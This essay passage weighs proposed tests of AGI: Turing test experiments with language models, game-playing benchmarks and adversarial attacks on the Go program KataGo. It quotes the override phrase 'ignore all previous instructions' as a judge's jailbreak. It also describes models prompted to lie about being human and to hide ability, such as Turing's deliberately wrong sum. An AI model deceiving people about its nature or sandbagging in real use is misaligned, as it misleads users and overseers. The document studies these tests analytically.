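The simplicity weights in the Legg-Hutter score are one possible distribution over tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention another, which includes only tasks of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. An alternative would be to keep every computable task but make those of human interest more likely.

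This gives up some mathematical neatness for a score that is closer to what people mean by AGI. It would greatly reduce the problem of trivial environments, and a system would have to be able to hold a conversation to score near the maximum. But no formula determines what people will be interested in, so somebody has to list the tasks or find a substitute, such as the games people choose to play, and update it as interests change.

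## Passing as a person online

A machine meets this criterion for human-level intelligence if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a person. Conversation can touch on almost any subject, so it can test many abilities without a list of tasks set in advance. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950, and several language models have now passed the standard version of his test.

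### Turing's game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to be worth discussing. He replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman in another room answer typed questions, and a judge tries to work out which is the woman while the man tries to mislead the judge. Turing asked how well judges would do if a machine took the man's place.

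Most researchers now use a simpler three-party Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at once and must say which is the person, while both try to appear human. Typing hides the machine's voice and appearance, which Turing thought irrelevant, but the judge can still ask about anything. In Turing's examples, the judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Judges can also follow up on a weak answer, and developers have no fixed list of questions to train on.

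Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, but he replied that nobody needs to worry about this if a machine does pass.

Turing never set a pass mark. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Some people have since read this as a rule that a machine passes by fooling 30% of judges. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling 33%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was unimpressed and posted a transcript of his own chat with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). His scepticism seems right, because judges who choose correctly two times out of three can tell the difference.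 Recent experiments use a mark of 50%, the rate judges would achieve by guessing.

### What happened in the standard test

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants took turns as the judge and as the human witness. The judge had five minutes with a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and each message could have at most 300 characters. A typical conversation had eight messages.

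The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules to rephrase what people type. In one prompt, they told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some recent news. A longer prompt also gave the model the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human across 1,023 games.

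| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A later experiment used 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

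A result near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. ELIZA served as a check on this, and the judges identified it as a machine far more often than chance. Under the 30% rule, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 would have passed overall even without the persona, although students identified both as machines about three times out of four.

GPT-4.5's 73% is harder to interpret, because a machine that nobody can distinguish from a person should score 50%. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they noticed differences between the two kinds of witness but were usually wrong about which was which. A commenter on the prediction market *AGI When?* pointed out that the judges would have done better by choosing at random. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own mental picture of a person and of an AI, and a machine can fit their picture of a person better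 than a real person does. They also note that some people would fit it better than others, and that the human witnesses might have caught up if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. GPT-4.5 did what Turing asked, but LLaMa-3.1 among the students is the better example of a machine that judges couldn't tell apart from people.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Questions about human experiences and the weather worked badly. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as ordering the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either.

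Passing under these conditions shows that a model can keep up a believable casual chat. It is weak evidence of ability in mathematics, planning or learning, because most judges never asked about them. A stricter examiner could use the same five minutes to ask ten hard questions, but models of this period already answered many hard questions better than most people do, so the examiner might identify the machine by its correct answers.

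### How much of the pass belongs to the prompt

A human wrote the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's score. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Still, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models were good at appearing human but less good at working out what it would take to do so. A harness built for a particular test raises the same difficulty, because its human designers also contribute to the score.

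A Finnish experiment removed most of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. The suggested prompt was to play a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes short, slightly careless messages, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The researchers used that prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue judges could have used.

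They expected the model to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games, the final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges were undecided. This result is consistent with guessing, but the sample is so small that it is also consistent with judges being right two thirds of the time. The games took 30 to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions because each participant was answering somebody else's questions at the same time.

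The Finnish judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two of them. In earlier games where people imitated other people, language had been the most reliable clue. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that results depend partly on how well the judges understand what current AI can do. If so, the same model could fail the test a few years later, once judges stop trusting colloquial language.

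### How much belongs to the judge

The transcripts from the five-minute tests contained more clues than people noticed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to pick out the human witness in 557 of the paired conversations. The human judges had been right in 54.6% of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI writing, in 89.4%.

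Giving the witness a persona lowered the accuracy of human judges from 68.5% to 39.9% and that of Claude from 95.8% to 59.0%, while GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4.5, which passed the test with human judges, therefore fails it when GPTZero is the judge.

GPTZero isn't necessarily the better judge of intelligence. It looks for statistical patterns in word choice, and Hager and colleagues found that it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Claude never mistook for a person. GPTZero seems to detect the writing of language models rather than machines in general. A very intelligent system could have such patterns in its writing, much as a brilliant person can have a foreign accent. The AI judges also had an advantage over the people, since they were released after the models they were judging and may have seen those models' writing in training.

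The rules of the test also affect accuracy. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game called Human or Not, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with one partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. Players had no human to compare the bot with, which normally makes the task harder. But the bots were also older and weaker than GPT-4.5, so these figures can't be used to determine which format is stricter.

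Speech gives judges many more cues than text does. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking with nine speech systems from 2025, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. They mixed these recordings with conversations between people and dialogues read out by text-to-speech software. Listeners told human from machine correctly 72.8% of the time. They judged the speech systems human in only 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system, so none passed. The systems kept track of the conversation almost as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular, they sounded emotionally flat, and they agreed and apologised too much.

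The researchers had removed recordings in which a system gave away that it was an AI, and many conversations in which people interrupted each other, because few systems could do that. The machines might therefore have done even worse in a live test. The systems are now more than a year old, though, and an hour-long test of a current one could have a different result. The text version of the test leaves out intonation, which shouldn't count against a machine if Turing was right that a voice has nothing to do with intelligence. But intonation matters a great deal to whether a machine can pass as a person on the telephone.

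### The demanding versions

More time and better judges make the five-minute test harder to pass. The best-known version of this harder test comes from a bet. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil took the other side, and the two staked $20,000 for charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

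A committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates in writing for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews per trial. The judges then say whether each candidate is human and rank all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine has to meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges call it human
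- its median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

Suppose the three judges rank the machine 3, 2 and 1, where 4 is the most human, so its median rank is 2. They rank the first foil 4, 4 and 3, the second 2, 1 and 4, and the third 1, 3 and 2, which gives medians of 4, 2 and 2. The machine ties with two foils, which is enough, so it passes if the first two judges also call it human, even though no judge ranked it the most human of the four and one ranked it the least.

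Even a machine that imitated people perfectly could fail, because judges who could only rank the candidates at random would let it meet the second condition only somewhat more than half the time. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't say how many the machine must pass, so the committee's decision on this could matter as much as the machine's ability. If the machine's chance of passing each trial were exactly one half, it would have a 7/8 chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only a 1/8 chance of passing all three.

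The rules also define a human as somebody whose intelligence has no help from machines, inside or outside the body. This keeps the bet a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human, because a judge can't paste answers into GPTZero, which did far better than unaided people on the five-minute transcripts.

A second version is the Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that every judge and every human competitor has expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails, and "adversarial" means that all of them do their best to expose the machine. These conditions are much harsher than those of the published experiments. But the pass mark is lenient, because only half the judges need to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors.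 With five human competitors, the AI passes if half the judges name a human as their best guess for the machine. It could therefore pass even if the other half identified it correctly, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing.

Nobody seems to have published a run of either test. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed conversations of an hour or more, expert judges and paid incentives as ideas for future work. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for a pass on the long test was May 2029. Forecasters also gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in answer to a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Another Metaculus question, on AGI, includes a test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. Andrew Ng's proposal in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* replaces chat with days of work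 at a computer.

So far there is little evidence that extra minutes alone help judges. In the 15-minute test, judges who exchanged more messages did no better, and Hager and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and length. But two hours would allow new kinds of questions. A judge could teach the witness an invented card game and then play it, or return to a story from the first ten minutes and ask for a different ending. An expert could combine these with tasks that current models still sometimes fail. The long tests seem harder mainly because judges could use the time well, but ordinary participants with no training might spend it on small talk.

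Two hours of typed conversation also fits easily into a current model's context window, so the interview would not test long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues found to be weak in GPT-5. A second interview two days later, in a new session, would test it with little extra effort.

### Impersonating a particular person

An even stricter test would require a machine to pass as a particular person to people who know her. For example, the judge could be Maria's sister, and the two witnesses could be Maria and a machine pretending to be Maria. This matters because a fraudster may want to imitate a relative, not just any human. No published test of this kind seems to exist, so what follows is about how to design one.

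The sister can ask two sorts of question. Some depend on private facts, such as the name of a childhood dog, and intelligence doesn't help much with these. If the sisters agreed last week on a random four-digit number, even a superintelligent impostor who hasn't seen it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. A mediocre impostor with Maria's diary, however, might answer every factual question correctly. Other questions concern how Maria thinks, such as what she would find funny about a neighbour's wedding or how she would break bad news. To answer those, an impostor needs a good model of her character, which seems much closer to intelligence.

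A tester could separate an impostor's access to information from its skill in using it by controlling what the impostor knows and adding a human impostor for comparison. Suppose a machine impersonates Maria to her sister, who identifies it 90% of the time when it knows only Maria's name and age, and 60% of the time after it has read ten years of Maria's messages. A skilled actor who studies the same messages is caught 75% of the time. The drop from 90% to 60% is due to access to the messages. The gap between 75% and 60% is the machine's advantage over the actor in using them, which includes its ability to read them all. Without the actor and the fixed set of messages, a failure would be hard to interpret, because the machine might only have lacked the facts.

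The closest real evidence comes from groups whose members share knowledge. The students in the five-minute tests could ask one another about lunch spots on campus, and they identified the machines more often than the Prolific participants did. But the researchers had given the models the current course list, the students did better with nearly every kind of question, and GPT-4.5 still fooled most of them. Segersven and Henttonen mention a study in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. They struggled because they hadn't lived as members of that group, and a machine that fails to pass as Maria may fail for the same reason. The rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet avoid the problem by making the foils strangers to the judges and letting every candidate invent a life story.

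### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block used an older form of Tim Maudlin's look-up table against the Turing test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a team that writes down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and sends the next line. The machine passes the test, but all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the team, and Block thought the machine itself had the intelligence of a toaster.

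Block's table, like Maudlin's, would be impossibly large. Even in a typical five-minute test, the judge could send four messages of up to 300 characters each. With only 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1200 possible inputs, or more than 10^1717, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those inputs are gibberish, but the machine still needs replies to them, and judges who typed nonsense were among the most accurate.

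Like Maudlin, Block thought the machine's size was irrelevant to what intelligence is. But his machine is a much weaker objection to using the test as evidence of intelligence. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that no table of this kind fits in the universe, so anything that actually passes must work out its replies in some more compact way. A judge can therefore rule out Block's machine when a system passes, without looking inside it.

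Real systems may pass by using tricks that work for only a few minutes. Segersven and Henttonen reply that critics such as Block underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. That is a fair answer to the worry about tricks, but not to Block, whose machine is perfectly fluent. Jones and Bergen add that slang alone can't produce a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the person beside it about half the time. But the persona raised GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73% without making the model more intelligent, so style must account for a good part of the score.

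### French's questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French raised the opposite objection in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He argued that the test would fail intelligent machines, because a judge can ask about associations that people have without knowing why. For example, the judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most people find it terrible, perhaps because it sounds like "flab" and "ugly". A judge could poll people on a hundred such questions beforehand and then see which witness gives the more typical answers. French thought that only something that had lived a human life in a human body would do well.

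He compared the test to one used on an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders decide that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar. Aeroplanes and bats fail this test, although they can fly.

Language models have weakened the case for French's prediction. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which carries many of these associations, so they may know that "Flugblogs" sounds unappetising without ever having eaten breakfast. Judges' questions about being in love or feeling the wind did little to expose the models. However, in a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model had mastered the slang and the facts but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

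The seagull argument doesn't depend on that prediction. An intelligent alien with no knowledge of human culture would still fail, as would a person from a distant country if the judge expected a local. Defenders can adopt Turing's position that passing is enough but not required. But then failing the Turing test is no evidence that a system falls short of AGI, so anyone who wants a criterion that a system can clearly fail will need a different one.

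### Why the test has a ceiling

Turing already saw that a machine would sometimes have to perform below its ability. In one of his examples, somebody asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764. Because a quick and correct answer would give it away, it waits about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is wrong by 100.

Modern systems have to hide much more. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier account of the same five-minute tests, reports that the successful prompt told the model to act like a 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge". The prompt ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test also told the model not to try to seem intelligent. This was good advice, because judges who identified the human by what the witness didn't know were right more often than most. A system also has to lie about being a machine, so one that refuses to deceive people fails no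 matter how capable it is.

As a result, the test can't detect superintelligence. Suppose one system matches an ordinary adult at everything and another could run a research institute. Both can play a student who is a bit vague about history, and both might score 50%. The more capable system might be a better actor and score 90%, but that would show skill at exploiting what judges expect of people. That skill is worth measuring because it could be dangerous, but it is only one ability among many.

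The ceiling affects AGI less, because a test of passing as human at least targets the human level. But scores stop tracking progress toward AGI too, because as models surpass people in more fields, more of the challenge is working out what an ordinary person wouldn't know.

### Choosing the better answer

The Strong Turing Test, proposed in 2024, keeps the paired format but has the judge choose the better answer rather than identify the human's. A system that wins 50% of the time counts as AGI, and one that wins 95% of the time counts as a superintelligence. The machine no longer gains anything by making mistakes or pretending to be a 19-year-old.

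Voting of this kind already happens on a large scale. Di Maio and colleagues describe LM Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It had collected more than 240,000 votes by January 2024. They point out that users can prefer a model that is obviously not human, which is why a vote on quality avoids the ceiling. But LM Arena compares models with one another, so its rankings don't show how often a model would beat a person.

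Both pass marks depend heavily on who the person is. A good model would win most contests on medicine, law or chemistry against a median adult with ten minutes and no reference books, and it might reach 95% without being close to superintelligent. To avoid a false pass at the higher mark, the person would have to be a leading expert on each question, with enough time to write a good answer. Averaging causes a problem at the lower mark, since a system could reach 50% by winning on half the questions and losing on all the others.

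The 95% mark also limits which questions testers can use. If both sides correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, the judge can only pick at random. If a fraction t of the questions end in such ties, the highest possible win rate is 1 − t/2, so a system can't reach 95% when more than 10% of the questions are ties, even if it gives the better answer to all the rest. Removing easy questions solves this, but then testers can't check whether the system answers them correctly, and models with uneven abilities sometimes fail to.

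A win rate is also a poor measure of how much better a system is. A system that is slightly better every time wins nearly every contest if judges can reliably detect small differences, but a far better system may win no more than 90% of contests if judges' preferences are noisy.

At the highest levels of ability, the test is limited by what the judges can understand. A judge who can't follow either of two proofs will tend to choose the one that reads better. Testers could restrict the questions to ones where the outcome shows who was right, such as forecasts or programs that have to run, but then the test would no longer need a judge.

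## Beating people at every game

The result of a game shows who did better, so nobody has to judge which of two answers is more impressive. This suggests defining an AGI as a system that can play any game about as well as people do, and a superintelligence as one that beats the best people at all of them.

Games are also useful for a definition because people and machines can play for the same score or directly against each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* points out that the difficulty rises with the level of competition, so improving models can keep testing one another long after they would have saturated an exam. Human opponents can't keep raising the difficulty, because a program that beats the world champion has no stronger person left to play. But people keep inventing games, and developers can't train a system on a game that doesn't exist yet.

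### From one game to any game

The famous game-playing programs were specialists. Deep Blue was limited to chess and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a human champion, to Go. DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned both games with a single method, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that its designers had to build the input and output layers by hand for each game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reusing a learning method from transferring a skill. It describes DreamerV3, a program that learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings but trained a separate player for each task, so none of the players could apply what the others had learned to a new game.

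General game playing is a research field that tries to build programs that can play games their designers have never seen. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a program receives the rules of a new game when play begins and has to interpret them and find a good strategy by itself. Barney Pell proposed an early version in 1992, in which software generated the games, and a group at Stanford University later set up competitions.

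A program that has a game's exact rules can look ahead by simulating moves. Most video games don't supply rules in that form, and players learn much of what they need by playing. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues therefore propose a harder test, described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. A system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. They consider this "a very hard challenge that we are nowhere near solving". They also wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen.

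### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, turned a similar idea into an experiment. They propose comparing AI systems with people on "all conceivable human games", meaning any game that people might design for other people to enjoy. They call this set the Multiverse of Human Games and give each game a probability based on how likely people are to create it and pass it on. A game that resembles chess therefore counts far more than an arbitrary set of rules nobody would want to play. The Legg-Hutter score, by contrast, weights tasks by simplicity alone.

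The researchers started from existing games, since nobody can sample games that don't exist yet. They took the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, which makes 7,500 entries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then rated the remaining games on whether they would work as short browser games with a numerical score and little need for specialist knowledge, which left 100 games.

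Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. The researchers played each version and asked for corrections an average of 4.7 times per game. Rebuilding the games avoided copyright problems and meant that a model could not have memorised the exact levels. In a check on ten games, 25 people rated the mechanics of the new version as 86% similar to the original, compared with 17% for an unrelated game.

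The human players were 106 people recruited online. Each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so about eleven people tried each game. Seven models from 2025 played all 100 games, but not in real time. The software paused the game every second and sent the model recent screenshots, a description of the game and the model's own notes. The model replied with the keys to press over the next second. Two minutes of game time took 120 replies and often at least 20 minutes of real time.

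The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. On 30% to 40% of the games, models scored below 1% of the median. Some failures look elementary. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first and then stopped. In a game based on Angry Birds, the model often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the targets.

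### How the score works

The figure of 8.5% is easy to misread as "about a twelfth as good as a person at a typical game". It comes from a calculation in two steps. On each game, the system's score is

100 × (system's points) / (median person's points)

with anything below 1 raised to 1 and anything above 10,000 reduced to 10,000. The overall score is the geometric mean of these 100 numbers. Here is what the rule does to four invented systems, with an ordinary average for comparison:

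| Invented system | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the median person on every game | 100 | 100 |
| Matches the median person on half, fails on half | 50.5 | 10 |
| Scores a tenth of the median on every game | 10 | 10 |
| Scores 100 times the median on half, fails on half | 5,000.5 | 100 |

The second system gets √(100 × 1) = 10, the same as the third, which plays no game well. The real models were between the two. If a model scored 1 on 35% of the games and 8.5 overall, its geometric mean on the rest was about 27, or roughly a quarter of the human level.

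The floor of 1 is arbitrary and has a large effect on the score. The second system would score about 3 with a floor of 0.1 and about 32 with a floor of 10. Fourati had the same problem, having to replace zeros before taking a geometric mean.

The fourth system is a worse problem for using the score as a criterion. It fails half the games completely and still scores exactly 100, because each enormous win offsets a failure. Such wins are possible in games where points accumulate for as long as the player survives. It would be more accurate to count the games on which a system at least matches the median person, which would give this system 50%.

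### Newer results

The models in that experiment are now about a year old or more. Ying and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6 on their ten public games using Claude Code, a harness for AI agents. It scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the original harness. Both the model and the harness had changed, and with only ten games, the margin of error for the older score ran from 2 to 17.

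*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, adapted existing web games so that software could read the internal state and check a player's progress. Its test, PlayerBench, uses 50 of these games, with 287 tasks. A typical task is to build four towers in a tower-defence game or destroy forty bricks with a bouncing ball. Fifteen people played the games for the first time, with the same instructions as the models.

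| Player | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 62.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| The same small model after training on other games | 31.2% | 15.0% |

The leading models made almost as much progress as people, though people still finished noticeably more tasks. "Almost certain failure" no longer describes how language models perform on unfamiliar games. However, these were published web games, so the training data may have included text about some of them.

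The scores of 8.5% and 90% of human ability, a year apart, are not directly comparable, because PlayerBench uses an ordinary average and different games. GameWorld, a test of 34 other browser games, allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2, one of the models that did so badly on AI GameStore, made 40.6% progress on GameWorld. The newer GPT-6.1 Terra made 69.2%, and an expert human player made 82.6%. The two models used different harnesses, but this looks like a rapid rise from about half the expert's level to more than four fifths, with a much higher starting point than 8.5% suggests.

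Models do worse when they have to discover rules that don't resemble anything familiar. For *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 70 new games made only of short strings of text. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, characters called Knaves start telling the truth when the Knights outnumber them. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested in the summer of 2026, won 50 of the 70 games.

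The researchers also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a plain description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games with the rules and 18 without them. The model would therefore do far better under a criterion based on classic general game playing, where programs receive the rules, than under one that requires players to work them out. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, but many of the players were keen on puzzles, and some games took them over an hour. The study doesn't show how many games an average adult would win. ARC-AGI-3 also uses small games without instructions, but its rules may be easier to discover. When Battleday and colleagues turned five of its games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people.

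### What "every" rules out

All these tests use a sample of games. No system could meet a criterion that literally requires beating people at every game, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

In some games, even perfect play can't guarantee a win. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists what mathematicians and programmers have established about the games on Google's Game Arena. Checkers, like noughts and crosses, is a draw with perfect play. In four in a row, on the standard board, the first player can always force a win, so a person who has memorised the strategy and moves first will beat a superintelligence every time. Testers can make the contest fairer by having each side go first equally often, as Game Arena does, but two perfect players would then each win half the games.

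Luck alone decides other games, such as snakes and ladders, so nobody can be good at them. Even where skill matters, the weaker player can win a short match. A player who wins 55% of individual games will lose a best-of-eleven match about 37% of the time.

Many games favour players with bodies, and Ying and colleagues include the Olympic Games in their multiverse. Others favour humans, or particular humans. For example, old friends have an advantage in a party game where players guess one another's secrets. Cooperative games may have nobody to beat, and some games have no agreed way to win. Popular Science cites *Red Dead Redemption*, an open-world western whose missions have clear outcomes but whose larger aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw.

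Winning can also be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. The simplest case is rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. When a game's strategies form a circle like this, no fixed strategy beats all the others, and there may be no best player.

### Superhuman or optimal

Yudkowsky's rule solves much of this problem by allowing a system to be either far better than all humans or optimal in each domain. A system that always draws at noughts and crosses is optimal, and so is one that loses at four in a row only when it moves second against perfect play. Every player of snakes and ladders is optimal, so any system meets the rule for that game. Restricting the criterion to cognitive tasks would exclude physical games.

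Judges can have trouble applying the repair. They can recognise optimal play only when somebody has solved the game, as a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer did for checkers in 2007. Before that, a judge watching a program draw every game against champions couldn't have told whether it was perfect or only as good as they were. This hardly matters in chess, because programs are so far ahead of people that they meet the other condition, being "far better". The problem remains for unsolved games in which the best people already play almost perfectly, because a machine has too little room to be far better than them.

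"Optimal" also has two meanings when opponents can make mistakes. It can describe play that no opponent can beat in the long run, or play that does best against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, game theorists regard choosing at random with equal probabilities as optimal because no opponent can beat it in the long run. But against a child who always chooses rock, random play only breaks even, while always choosing paper wins every round. Always choosing paper also makes the player vulnerable to anyone who notices. A criterion therefore has to state whether it rewards being hard to beat or being good at beating actual opponents. For comparisons with people, the second seems closer to what most people mean by "superhuman".

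### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any professional, yet it lost to a program trained solely to defeat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe this attacker in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond in any position. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

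The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was running at a superhuman setting. KataGo gets stronger when it examines more positions before each move, but even at 10 million positions per move it lost 72% of its games to the attacker.

The attacker is not a strong Go player. Go players capture stones by surrounding them, and the attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. Human amateurs see the danger easily and beat the attacker, even though KataGo beats professionals, any of whom would easily beat those amateurs. Strong human players have also learned the trick and can use it to beat KataGo and several similar programs without a computer's help.

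KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one of their own, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been built for, so the researchers trained new attackers.

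| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other attackers all used variations on the ring. A person can defend against one variation as easily as another, but the program apparently had to learn each separately. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The resulting program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have its blind spots exploited.

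The defences brought win rates at 65,536 positions well below the original attacker's and made attackers do more work to find a new weakness. Still, anybody who had seen the program play professionals would be surprised that it loses 42% of its games to such a weak opponent.

### Can a superhuman player be beatable?

A program can beat the best people in ordinary play and still be beatable by some person. Suppose it plays 1,000 people, wins every game against 995 of them, and loses 95% of its games against the other five, who know a trick. Its average win rate is above 99.5%. This roughly matches the "weakly superhuman" level on Yudkowsky's scale, which means better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. Strictly, KataGo fell below even that level when the first person learned to beat it consistently, although the program itself hadn't changed.

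A judge can avoid verdicts that expire in this way by stating how opponents may prepare. KataGo passes easily if opponents must play it without special study, but fails if they can search a copy of it for weaknesses beforehand. The second rule is severe, because nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and so nobody knows how many such weaknesses people have. People do have a clear advantage in learning from a loss. A professional who lost to the ring trick would work out what had happened and probably not fall for it a third time, while KataGo would keep losing in the same way. A match in which both sides can learn between games would measure that difference directly.

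Exploitable weaknesses shouldn't disqualify a system from being AGI, because the standard is human ability and people have weaknesses too. They matter more for superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to notice any better course of action that a person can see. KataGo fails this test even at Go whenever it misses that the ring needs saving and an amateur can see it. A program can therefore perform excellently on average and still fall short of what people usually expect of a superintelligence.

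### Equal practice and equal thinking time

Togelius and his colleagues think that a fair test has to give machines and people the same time to learn. In Popular Science's comparison, a program needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually understand a new game in under ten hours. The program therefore took about four times as many hours as a person would. It also made more than fifty times as many key presses, assuming the person pressed two keys a second for ten hours, or 72,000 in total.

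Practice on other games is harder to account for. The small Qwen model in the PlayerBench table more than doubled its progress after training on 307 hours of recordings from 518 other games, which is about as much as a person would play in ten months at an hour a day. Excluding such training would be strange if the human players could draw on years of playing games. However, the researchers had labelled the model's recordings with goals and progress and gave extra repetitions to the actions that led to success, and few people get practice material that well organised. One easy rule to enforce is to use games released after the model's training ended, let both sides draw on whatever they already know, and give them equal hours with the new game.

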